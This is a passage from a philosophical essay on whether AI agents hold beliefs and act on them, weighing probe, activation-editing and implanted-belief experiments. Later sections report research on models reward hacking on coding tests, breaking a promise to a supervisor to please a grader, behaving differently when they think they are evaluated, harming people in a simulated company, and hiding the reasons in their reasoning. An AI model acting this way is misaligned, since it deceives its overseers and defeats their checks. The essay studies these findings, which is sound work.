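Researchers also choose which categories to probe for. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the Othello results differ greatly depending on whether one classifies the game by colour or by player. They worry that researchers may find their own concepts in a model and miss the ones it uses.

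Editing the model's activations can help rule out these possibilities. Suppose it is black's turn, and part of a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can play in the empty square because this encloses the white disc. The experimenter changes the activations so that the probe reads the white disc as black, but leaves the input moves the same. On the edited board, the move no longer encloses that disc, so it is illegal unless it encloses white discs along another line. If the model stops predicting the move, it was presumably using the state that the experimenter changed. Li and colleagues made edits like this, and the model's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

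Goldstein and Levinstein mention later evidence that the model uses a patchwork of rules of thumb as well as the board. Its training is another reason to hesitate before saying that it acts on beliefs about the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that it learned to predict legal moves chosen at random, whereas a program like AlphaZero learns to win. We could say that Othello-GPT wants to name a legal move, much as Frankish says that an LLM wants to play the chat game. But it never has any other aim, so we can't tell whether the same state would also help it to win, or to lose on purpose.

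### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have set for an internal state to represent something.

- **Information:** the state makes it more probable that something is so, as smoke does for fire.
- **Causal power:** the state helps to produce the system's behaviour.
- **Reasoning:** its effects follow patterns that we would recognise as ordinary reasoning.
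- **Structure:** the relations between states mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map do.
- **Selection:** the state carries its information because something like evolution or learning favoured states that did.

A successful probe is evidence of the first condition, and a successful edit is evidence of the second. The third, which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, also requires the state's effects to make sense as reasoning from what it represents. For example, a state that represents a bridge as closed should make a delivery program look for another route. If it made the program start listing prime numbers instead, it would have causal power but would not meet the third condition.

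Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs meet all five conditions but don't infer that LLMs have beliefs. On nearly every theory, they say, a believer must also have dispositions to act. Even Fodor, who thinks beliefs are inner representations, requires them to play the right role in the whole system, generally alongside desires.

### Making the difference

An edit shows that changing a state changes what happens. List states more exactly what it takes for a mental state to be what he calls the difference-making cause of an action. Two things must be true:

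1. If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

His example is someone who raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The person would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes but, given that intention, would still have raised it if the room had been slightly warmer.

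The second condition excludes states that are necessary for an action but don't explain it. Suppose a user asks an LLM agent for the sales figures, the agent opens the blue folder, and one of its internal states keeps its commands grammatical. If an experimenter removes this state, the agent produces gibberish and the folder stays shut, so the first condition holds. But the agent is in the same state when it opens any other folder, so the second condition fails. A state that represents the sales figures as being in the blue folder could meet both conditions. The agent wouldn't have opened that folder without this state, and with it would have opened the folder even if the user had worded the request differently.

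The first condition also shows why List thinks we should often explain an act by a belief or intention rather than by the exact physical state of the brain. If a few neurons had fired differently but the intention had been the same, the voter would still have raised an arm, so the exact pattern of firing fails the first condition. Likewise, many slightly different patterns of activation might lead an LLM agent to the blue folder, provided they all represent the figures as being there.

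The conditions can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the coffee drinker goes to the kitchen for coffee but would have gone anyway to answer the phone. Her desire for coffee fails the first condition, although she acts on it. We can deal with this by describing the action in more detail, since she wouldn't have opened the cupboard if she had only wanted to answer the phone. Deviant causal chains are harder to exclude, because a climber whose hands always slipped at the thought of letting go would satisfy both conditions.

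### The bridge

To count as a belief, a state must also affect the agent's behavior in the right way, which depends on what the agent wants. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs would help both a model that wants to inform people and one that wants to deceive them, though the two would say quite different things. An experimenter can make the right effect easier to identify by giving the agent a known goal and changing how much it can gain or lose.

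Suppose a delivery agent has to choose between a safe road and a bridge. If the bridge is open, it saves 30 minutes compared with the road. If the bridge is closed, the agent has to turn back and loses 60 minutes. Let *p* be its probability that the bridge is open. Its expected saving from trying the bridge, in minutes, is:

30*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 90*p* − 60

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 2/3. If the loss falls to 30 minutes, the expected saving is 30*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 30, which is positive if *p* is greater than 1/2. In general, if the possible gain is *G* and the possible loss is *L*, the agent should try the bridge when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*).

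A message now arrives: "Bridge closed this morning, may have reopened." Suppose the agent concludes that the bridge is open with probability 0.6. If it would lose 60 minutes by finding the bridge closed, trying the bridge loses 6 minutes on average, so it should take the road. If it would lose only 30 minutes, trying the bridge saves 6 minutes on average, so it should try the bridge. The agent's belief about the bridge is the same in both cases, but it supports different choices.

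A simpler program might avoid the bridge whenever a message contains the word "closed", so it would take the road in both cases. The table compares this program with agents that have different probabilities.

| Loss if the bridge is closed | Probability needed | Agent with *p* = 0.3 | Agent with *p* = 0.6 | Agent with *p* = 0.8 | Program that reacts to "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2/3 | Road | Road | Bridge | Road |
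| 30 minutes | 1/2 | Road | Bridge | Bridge | Road |
| 10 minutes | 1/4 | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge | Road |

A slightly better program could react to the numbers too, and try the bridge whenever the possible loss is 30 minutes or less. With this one message, it would behave just like the agent that estimates a 0.6 probability that the bridge is open. The experimenter could tell them apart by changing the evidence. If a later message makes it more likely that the bridge is open, the agent should start to accept larger losses, while the program would still switch at 30 minutes. A long enough list of rules could imitate this, so the experimenter should also edit the agent's internal state. Raising its estimate from 0.6 to 0.8, without changing the message, should make it try the bridge when the possible loss is 60 minutes.

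Changing the goal is another good check. Suppose the customer now wants a photograph of the bridge without any traffic. A state that represents the bridge as closed should then send the agent towards it, whereas a habit of avoiding the bridge at the word "closed" would still keep the agent away.

We shouldn't expect every believer to switch at exactly 2/3. If the company refunds any parcel more than 45 minutes late, losing 60 minutes may be far more than twice as bad as losing 30, so the agent should be more careful. The important thing is that its choices change in the right direction when the evidence or the stakes change.

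The method also avoids Herrmann and Levinstein's problem with bets. An LLM agent can't spend a dollar, but if it steers reliably towards early deliveries, minutes can replace money. For instance, if it tries the bridge when it could lose 40 minutes but not when it could lose 50, its probability must be between 40/70 and 50/80, or about 0.57 and 0.63.

### Acting on an assumption

People sometimes act on things they don't believe. An engineer who thinks a lift will never carry more than ten people may still assume twenty when she designs it, because a mistake would be so serious. Philosophers call this acceptance. Friedman and Duede, who take the notion from Michael Bratman, argue that present probes can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that merely accepts it, because what a model accepts can also guide its behaviour, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent.

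Friedman and Duede suggest that what a person believes responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas what she accepts depends on what is at stake. In the bridge example, the stakes should change the agent's route but not the probability it assigns. Suppose that, for the same message, a probe reads 0.6 when the agent could lose 30 minutes and 0.2 when it could lose 60. The agent would then seem to be assuming the worst for safety's sake. They think that just designing suitable data for such a probe would take research, so they want experimenters to study how models behave across many settings, with varied evidence and stakes, as well as looking inside them.

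### Goals that pull against each other

We can infer a probability from an agent's choices only if it weighs things in roughly the same way each time. Suppose our delivery agent pays a £5 toll to save five minutes, then takes a ten-minute detour to avoid a £3 toll. Each choice might follow correctly from what the agent wanted most at that moment, but doing the opposite both times would have saved it five minutes and £2.

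Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that a system like this is less of an agent. He distinguishes outcome-directed systems, which behave in ways that bring about certain outcomes whatever is happening inside them, from goal-directed systems, which do so by means of real internal representations. We could call the delivery agent outcome-directed after watching its routes, but to call it goal-directed we would have to find internal states that represent its goals and how to reach them.

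Anyone who ascribes goals on the basis of behaviour, as Dennett does, already requires some coherence, because goals wouldn't explain the behaviour of a system that keeps undoing its own work. But if goals are real inner states, a system could have one state for saving time and another for saving money, with nothing to make them work together. Shea therefore thinks that people who believe in such states should also require coherence. In his example, he would like to eat a lot at a buffet, but his friends would think less of him, so he has to weigh food against status in a fairly stable way. He regards coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. He also thinks the danger of incoherence grows as a system gets better at planning, because it then has more ways to undermine its own goals.

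This coherence is different from the coherence on Herrmann and Levinstein's list, which concerns whether the sentences a model marks as true fit together. It also seems necessary for being much of an agent overall, but not for acting on a belief in a particular case. A man on a diet who opens a tin because he believes there are biscuits in it acts on that belief, even though doing so undermines his diet. We can tell which belief he acted on because we know a good deal about what people on diets want. With an unfamiliar machine, we may need its choices to fit together before we can tell.

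### The market on Fridays

Beliefs should also change when the evidence does. On the standard Bayesian view, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe, someone who learns a new fact should replace their old probabilities with their probabilities *given* that fact. Suppose the delivery agent has a probability of 0.6 that the bridge is open, and a driver reports that it is closed. This driver makes such a report 80 per cent of the time when the bridge is closed and 10 per cent of the time when it is open. The agent's new probability that it is open should be:

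(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16

Now suppose that the report comes from a joker who says "closed" half the time when the bridge is closed and 40 per cent of the time when it is open. The new probability that the bridge is open should be 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55, so the agent should still try the bridge if it risks losing only 30 minutes. The agent should give the two reports different weights even though they contain the same word.

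Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, sets a lower standard for reasoning. People need only be *able* to revise their beliefs with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have, even if they rarely do. For example, a man may be so fond of a friend that he can't accept that she stole from him. Helton can still count his trust in her as a belief, because it is his affection that keeps him from revising it, and he could revise it if the affection faded.

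Helton's main example is Sheryl, who has a small brain injury that leaves her unable to change her view that the farmers' market is on Fridays. She sees flyers saying it has moved to Sunday, her friends keep telling her, and she even comes across the market on a Sunday. She still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. If her view were a belief, she ought to revise it, but she can't. Helton therefore says it must be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

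This sounds wrong at first, because Sheryl sincerely says that the market is on Fridays, reasons from it and acts on it. Helton replies that states other than belief can do all of this. Someone who pretends to be an elephant swings an arm like a trunk without believing that he has one. A more serious case is the teenager in the novel *Uncle Vampire*, who insists that her uncle is a vampire and arranges much of her life around it. She invented this to cope with his abuse. Helton thinks it more natural to call this a long-lasting pretence than a belief, since the girl knows what her uncle really does.

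The teenager has another belief that explains her fantasy, but Sheryl doesn't seem to have a hidden belief about Sundays. If we deny that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays, we still need some state that represents it as being on Fridays and leads her to go there. That state explains her trips in most of the ways a belief would. Even so, whether a state can be revised is good evidence about what it represents. If a state in the delivery agent stayed the same no matter what anyone reported about the bridge, we would have little reason to think it represented whether the bridge was open.

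As Goldstein and Levinstein allow, Helton's requirement may exclude beliefs stored in an LLM's fixed weights, which philosophers would call dispositional, but not the occurrent beliefs it forms while running. Suppose the training text left a model with a standing tendency to treat a bridge as open, and the bridge has since closed for good. Developers could change this tendency by retraining the model, but that wouldn't show that the model itself can revise it, any more than a surgeon's ability to repair Sheryl's injury shows that she can. Within a conversation, though, the model can read that the bridge has closed and plan another route.

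A model that had beliefs only while running would be a strange sort of believer, but comparing its weights to Sheryl's injury may be too harsh. Sheryl goes to the market on Friday whatever anyone shows her, while the model changes its route as soon as it reads that the bridge has closed. Because it can't remember the change in its next conversation, it is more like a man who reads the flyer every week, agrees that the market is on Sunday, and has forgotten by Friday. We would say he had beliefs about the market but a bad memory. Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to require that an LLM's beliefs remain stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. An LLM agent with a file of notes can keep the information for longer, by recording that the bridge has closed and reading the note the next day.

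### Five grades

These requirements form a rough scale, from containing information to revising a belief. The table applies the scale to a state that might represent whether the bridge is open, and lists some authors who would require each grade.

| Grade | What an experimenter would find | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information present | A probe can read from the activations whether the bridge is open | Nearly everyone who looks for beliefs inside a system, but as a first step only |
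| 2. Information used | Editing the state changes the route | Dretske, who also requires that the system learned to use the state because of the information it carries |
| 3. Use that fits the goals | The same state leads to different routes when the stakes or the goal change | Davidson, Stalnaker, List |
| 4. Use that is stable across tasks | The state also guides the arrival time that the agent gives the customer, and rewording the message makes little difference | Goldstein and Levinstein, Herrmann and Levinstein, and Dennett in terms of behaviour |
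| 5. Revision on evidence | A reliable report changes the state more than a joker's does | Helton, in the weaker form of being able to revise; Dung, for acting for reasons |

A system can reach a higher grade in one respect while missing a lower one in another. Sheryl's view of the market, for instance, reaches the fourth but not the fifth. A model might revise its view of the bridge sensibly when planning a route but ignore that view when writing to the customer.

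Generous authors differ in how much of this they require. Floridi and Sanders require none of it, because their agents needn't have beliefs. Butlin doesn't require the third grade for agency, but the forward search he calls action for reasons comes close to it. List requires the third grade and accepts a system's behaviour as evidence that the system meets it. Dennett in effect requires the fourth, since a belief that explained only one act would hardly help anyone predict a system, but he doesn't require a separate inner state for each belief. Cappelen and Dever would start from the fact that a system answers questions and infer that it has whatever answering requires.

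Some cautious authors could change their minds if a system did well enough. Swanepoel argues that AI systems are not agents because they lack the beliefs and desires that agency requires, so a system that reached the third grade or higher would count against her view. It would also be harder to argue that an LLM is only a parrot if its choices changed with both the evidence and the stakes.

Others would not be satisfied even by all five. Barandiaran and Jaeger would say the delivery agent still does nothing to keep itself in existence. Zhang and Varshney would say the agent only simulates having reasons, because it isn't conscious. Popa could grant that the agent uses its information about the bridge intelligently and revises that information well, but still point out that it was a person who wanted the parcel delivered.

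## Do present AI systems act on what they represent as true?

A test of the delivery agent would change what it represents about the bridge but not its goal. Researchers have run similar tests on real language models by training them on invented documents, putting claims in their prompts or editing their activations. Any of these methods can change more than a belief, which is why much of the debate about the results is over what else changed.

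### Cakes at 450 degrees

Most cakes bake at about 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, believe that the usual temperature is 450°F. They described a world where this is true and had an LLM write documents from that world, such as textbooks and news articles. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Researchers call this synthetic document finetuning. The team tried it on 24 false facts, from minor news items to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

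A model that has read "450°F" thousands of times will repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the temperature mattered but wasn't mentioned. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, to discuss safety in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The trained models usually relied on the false fact, though less often when that fact was absurd. The false law of gravity also affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

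This comes close to the definition of acting on a belief, because the user wants the same oven software either way and what the model writes depends on which temperature it has learned. A sceptic can answer that the training made "450" a more likely number wherever ovens come up. That explains the oven software better than it explains the maintenance budget. But the invented world in the documents included some consequences of the false fact, so the documents may have covered a few of these inferences too.

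Stating the false fact in the prompt, without any training, also worked well on such tasks. But prompted and trained models responded differently when Slocum and colleagues challenged them. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and they had a second LLM argue with it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, unless it was very implausible, and often tried to persuade the second LLM. Getting a trained model to reason for longer made almost no difference.

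The researchers treat this robustness as a sign of deep belief, but resistance to evidence can also count against belief. Because no evidence could sway Sheryl, Helton denied that she believed the market was on Fridays. The model has more reason to hold firm than Sheryl did, since it has read thousands of documents supporting its claim and heard only one opponent dispute it. To tell a well-supported belief from a fixed habit, experimenters would have to vary the quality of the contrary evidence and see whether the model's responses change with it.

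Some models were also inconsistent. The one with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated it. Dennett would find it hard to say which law this model believed. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states could say that the model had two competing states, and that the question determined which one took effect.

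Slocum and colleagues also used probes to read the model's internal state. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any single internal pattern that would separate false from true. They found one that identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. The invented documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, so this probe may be detecting that difference rather than disbelief. To test whether the model uses the state these probes read, researchers would have to edit that state and see whether the oven software changes.

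### Believing a fact or going along with it

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, had to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. They wanted a single model that would believe any false fact they put in a labelled slot in its prompt. The original model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes used such facts, but its answers nearly always cited the prompt, with phrases like "the provided facts state". So they counted only answers that used the fact without citing the prompt.

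Researchers trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact in the slot, and then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted rose from 9 per cent before this training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the model gave way more often than a model trained on documents about that particular fact.

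Next they rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the slot, even in its chain of thought. Its scores improved further on several tests. They point out that this training could have taught the model to stop mentioning the slot without changing how much it believed the fact.

To check whether the trained model silently disbelieved the false facts, they used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in a July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations. The lens estimates how an activation in a middle layer affects the final output and translates the activation into words, including words the model never produces. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared strongly when the original model processed an answer based on a false fact. These words hardly appeared in the trained model, where a false fact in the slot looked much like a true one.

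This is decent evidence that the trained model doesn't internally represent the fact as false. It is weaker evidence of belief, because a model that had stopped tracking whether statements were true would give the same result. There is some sign of this, since the trained model also reacted less than the original to false statements outside the slot. But it could still tell real places and things from invented ones nearly as well as before. Sutradhar and Roger also used the lens only to read the activations, as a probe does, and not to change them.

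### A belief that failed to guide learning

Our beliefs normally affect what we learn from experience. A woman who thinks bluffing is part of poker can bluff every week without coming to see herself as a liar. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief could protect a model in the same way.

Earlier research found that models that learn to cheat on coding tests can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. It also found that telling the model throughout training that cheating is acceptable there can prevent this. Jose and Stastny asked whether a model that already believed cheating was acceptable there would still need to be told. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that such cheating helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then passed tests like those of Slocum and colleagues. It defended the view when challenged,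 applied it in related tasks and approved of its own cheating.

They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that models earned reward by cheating. Runs of the models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without them. Stating in the prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the problem.

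A sceptic will conclude that the documents only taught the model to speak well of cheating. Jose and Stastny offer a more specific explanation, that the documents had to override the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct, and may have strengthened it. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, a new association, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views.

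It's also debatable whether this tests acting on a belief. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights according to reward, and the adjustment needn't depend on anything the model would conclude from its experience. Similarly, someone may sincerely believe that British spiders are harmless and still become more afraid each time she finds one in the bath. We infer that her belief doesn't control her fear, not that she never held it. Still, the result shows that a model can pass every current test for an implanted belief without the belief having an effect its developers were counting on.

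### What does the dog want?

A dog whines at the door. Its owner thinks it needs to go out, so she opens the door, and the dog runs off to play. The dog may have wanted her to think it needed to go out, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest watching what the dog does when she is plainly sceptical. If it whines exactly as before, that is some evidence that the whining is just a habit.

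Some researchers think it is at best difficult to say what a language model believes and wants, and that there may sometimes be no fact of the matter. A prompt that sets up a situation for the model makes this harder, because the model may treat the situation as a part to play or may come to believe what the prompt says. If it then says something false, it could be lying, acting or mistaken. They recommend putting the model in closely related situations that should change its beliefs, and checking whether its actions change accordingly.

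But we can infer a model's belief from a change in its behaviour only if we know its goal, and vice versa. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* when they tried to find out whether a model's goal was to do what its developers intend or to please the automated grader that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

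The researchers first took models they had already trained to please a known party, trained them on documents saying that some authority preferred a certain style of code, and watched whether they adopted the style. This test failed because the models adopted the style whichever authority the documents named. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a style, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Its new belief about the law had changed its belief about the leadership, so its behaviour couldn't show which of them it cared about.

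Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy read documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other read documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it later needed to finish its work. The table shows what we would expect under different goals and how often the copies broke the promise. Both versions come from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that left out safety training.

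| | Copy that read: grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Copy that read: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| A model that wants to please the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| A model that wants to please the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| A model that wants to be honest regardless | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A model that wants to finish regardless | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
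| Early in training | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| Late in training | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

The later version behaves much as we would expect if it wanted to please the grader. In their coding-style experiments, the researchers measured such differences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. On that scale, the gap here is about 4.2 for the later version (ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91)) and about 0.7 for the earlier one.

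The documents described situations like the test, so the models may only have continued a familiar story. Højmark and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing what each party rewarded, not how any AI system behaved. The comparison between versions is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the earlier version was given the same documents and changed much less. The later version may just have been better at learning from documents, but in the experiments on style, its sensitivity grew mainly where the grader was one of the parties. When the documents contrasted users with the leadership, for example, its sensitivity changed little over the course of training.

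This is the best evidence so far that a present system acts on a belief, because the two copies presumably have the same goal and differ in what they represent. But it comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents also had side effects. Both copies of the earlier version kept their promises more often than that version had before this training, possibly because reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient. In complicated tasks, the models often failed to recall what they had learned.

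### Is this real?

A model's beliefs about its own situation may matter more than its beliefs about subjects such as baking. In Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, a model that had an opportunity to harm people in a simulated company did so more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, and something in the scenario may have caused both what the model wrote and what it did.

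The simplest way to try to change what a model represents as true is to tell it something different. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to output a certain marker in evaluations. When the prompt said that the situation was not an evaluation, the marker nearly disappeared. When the prompt said that the model was in deployment (ordinary use), the marker declined much less. The paper suggests this is because a model in deployment might still be under evaluation. If so, the model was responding to what the prompts implied. Alternatively, the first prompt may have worked better because it contained the word "evaluation", which the training had tied to the marker.

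Editing activations is a more direct test of whether a model's internal state affects its behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues altered a model's activations and made it behave more as it would in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues report another case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they steered the model's activations against this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. An earlier system card, for Claude Opus 4.8, had reported only a correlation. In about 5 per cent of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, activations showed signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned.

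On a generous reading, the Fable 5 result is evidence that the model was using the representation. The result satisfies the second of the five grades, but a general drop in reward doesn't show that the model used the representation as a believer would. Impairing a driver's hearing would also change how she drives, without telling us much about what she believed.

Other interventions have had less effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attempt to suppress two models' awareness of being evaluated did not increase their self-preservation scores. The scores should have risen if the models had been hiding such a tendency during tests. But a model with nothing to hide would behave the same whether or not it believed it was being tested, just as a shopper who doesn't want to steal behaves the same whether or not she believes the cameras are on.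 The null result may therefore mean that the models don't act on this belief, that they had no hidden tendency, or that the intervention failed to suppress their awareness.

It is also uncertain what these edits change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that probes for this kind of awareness may be detecting the prompt's format instead. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b towards flattery raised its awareness of evaluation about as much as steering it towards scheming did. A sceptic can therefore argue that a model which seems to see through a test may just be trying to meet the researchers' expectations. Someone more willing to attribute beliefs to models can reply that working out what researchers expect also requires beliefs. The two explanations differ mainly in the goal they attribute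 to the model, and we can't tell from the steering experiment which is right.

### Knowing and not doing

Models sometimes seem to have the right belief but do not act on it.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this "knowing-doing gap" using bandit problems, which are choices between slot-machine levers. The model had to score each lever by taking its average payout so far and adding a bonus if it had been tried only a few times. A lever that has paid 0.5 on average over two pulls can outrank one that has paid 0.6 over ten, because we know less about it. The model's written calculation identified the best lever in 89 per cent of cases, but its choices did not reliably follow its calculations.

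*PaperGuide* (2026) applied the same test to a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with three levers and 3,200 choices. It calculated correctly only 13.7 per cent of the time, and when it did, it chose the right lever in 41.6 per cent of cases. A version with further training reached 50.3 per cent. Random choice would be right a third of the time, so the original model's calculations seem to have had little influence on its choices.

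Sceptics may say that the model never knew which lever was best and only wrote out the kind of calculation the prompt asked for. Those who think it did know can reply that people also act against their own correct calculations, as when a man works out that he can't afford a car and buys it the same afternoon. But the rest of the man's behaviour gives us plenty of evidence that he understood the sum, whereas the calculation is nearly all the evidence we have about the model. The model's choice might even have been consistent with what it knew, if it didn't care about the payouts or preferred familiar levers.

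Researchers can also look for a model's knowledge in its activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) did this with medical cases written by doctors, some of which described a hazard. Given one hazardous case and one harmless one, a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B would rate the hazardous one higher 98.2 per cent of the time. In its answers, the model flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards.

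The paper reports a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but it gets this number by subtracting figures that measure different things. An examiner could rank every script correctly and still fail too few candidates because she set the pass mark too low. The researchers also taught the probe which cases were hazardous, while nobody had taught the model to use the same activations. The safest conclusion is that the information was present and the model often failed to use it. Whether that counts as knowing depends on whether a belief has to be available for the model to use.

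### Estimating beliefs and goals together

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to estimate what a model believed and what it wanted at the same time. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being. They estimated what it wanted with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values of the maze positions that would best explain the model's moves.

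They then compared each move with the best one available given those estimates:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to being in a square where going left is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and 0.4 to being in a square where the values are reversed. Going left has an expected value of 0.6 and going up has 0.4. If the model goes up, the gap is 0.2. If it goes left, the gap is zero, even if it is in the second square, because left had the higher expected value given what it believed.

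Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. But the probes identified the model's exact square only 13.1 per cent of the time after it had reasoned, down from 34.8 per cent. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves closer to the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise, though the activations may by then have mostly carried information about the chosen move.

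These figures depend on an estimate of what the model wanted, and that estimate was poor. It correctly predicted 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, while guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent right. Some moves that seem to conflict with the model's beliefs may therefore fit goals that the researchers failed to identify. The researchers also made separate estimates for before and after reasoning, so part of the improvement might come from the change in estimate.

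A few cases are less open to this objection. In three of them, the model walked into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked whether that direction was blocked. Walking into a wall leaves the model where it was, so it is hard to think of a goal that would explain the move. However, Okcu and colleagues asked the question in a separate run, so the model may have represented the wall differently when it moved.

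### The reasons a model gives

Okcu and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its moves in the maze. They combined the prompt from one position with part of the reasoning from another, and made the model choose a move immediately. The model gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and the move it had originally made from the position in the prompt only 13 to 17 per cent.

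Adding a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move could change its choice. The model switched every time if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its first choice, and 62.5 per cent of the time if it had been at least 95 per cent sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than one case in ten.

This rules out the view that the written reasoning has no effect on what the model does, at least for this model. It gives weaker support to the idea that the model acts on its beliefs about the maze, because the prompt still contained a map of its true position and the model mostly followed reasoning about a different one. On a generous reading, the model may be like a walker who trusts directions in her own handwriting over what she can see. Sceptics will say that it continues whatever text comes before, and that it treats a sentence such as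 "the correct move is left" as a cue rather than as evidence. Researchers could test these readings by adding claims from sources of different reliability, as with the driver and the joker, and checking whether the model gives them different weight.

Okcu and colleagues had much less success when they edited activations. Steering the model towards a particular move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than an edit in a random direction. Replacing its entire state over the last twelve tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent. They don't conclude that the activations were irrelevant, since other edits might have worked. For now, it is easier to show that a written sentence changed a model's action than to find the internal state that did.

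The written reasoning may also leave out or postpone the real reason. The model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the model announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before. The announcement may still be true, since people also make up their minds before they say so. Omissions are more worrying. In tests designed to reveal this, the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger used reward to train a model not to mention a source it still relied on.

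Anscombe holds that someone who acts intentionally can say why, so a model that has learned to leave out its real reason would fail her test. Dennett and List don't require an agent to report its reasons accurately. They could still count the later o3 version as acting on a belief about the grader, because reversing the belief reversed what it usually did, whatever reasons it gave.

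## Which thing would have the beliefs and do the acting?

Højmark and colleagues gave o3 new beliefs about the grader by training it further, which changed its weights. Okcu and colleagues changed a model's move in the maze just by adding a sentence to its input. In both cases people would say that "the model" had taken something in and acted on it. But the training had a lasting effect on the network, while the sentence affected a single run.

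Suppose a user asks an LLM agent for last year's sales figures. The agent opens the right folder, finds it empty and writes "The file is missing" in its notes. By now the conversation is too long for the model to process, so the software starts a new one that contains only the user's request and the notes. In the new conversation, the agent searches the backups and finds a copy. It tells the user, "The file was missing, so I looked for a copy," but it isn't obvious what "I" refers to.

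### Four things called "the AI"

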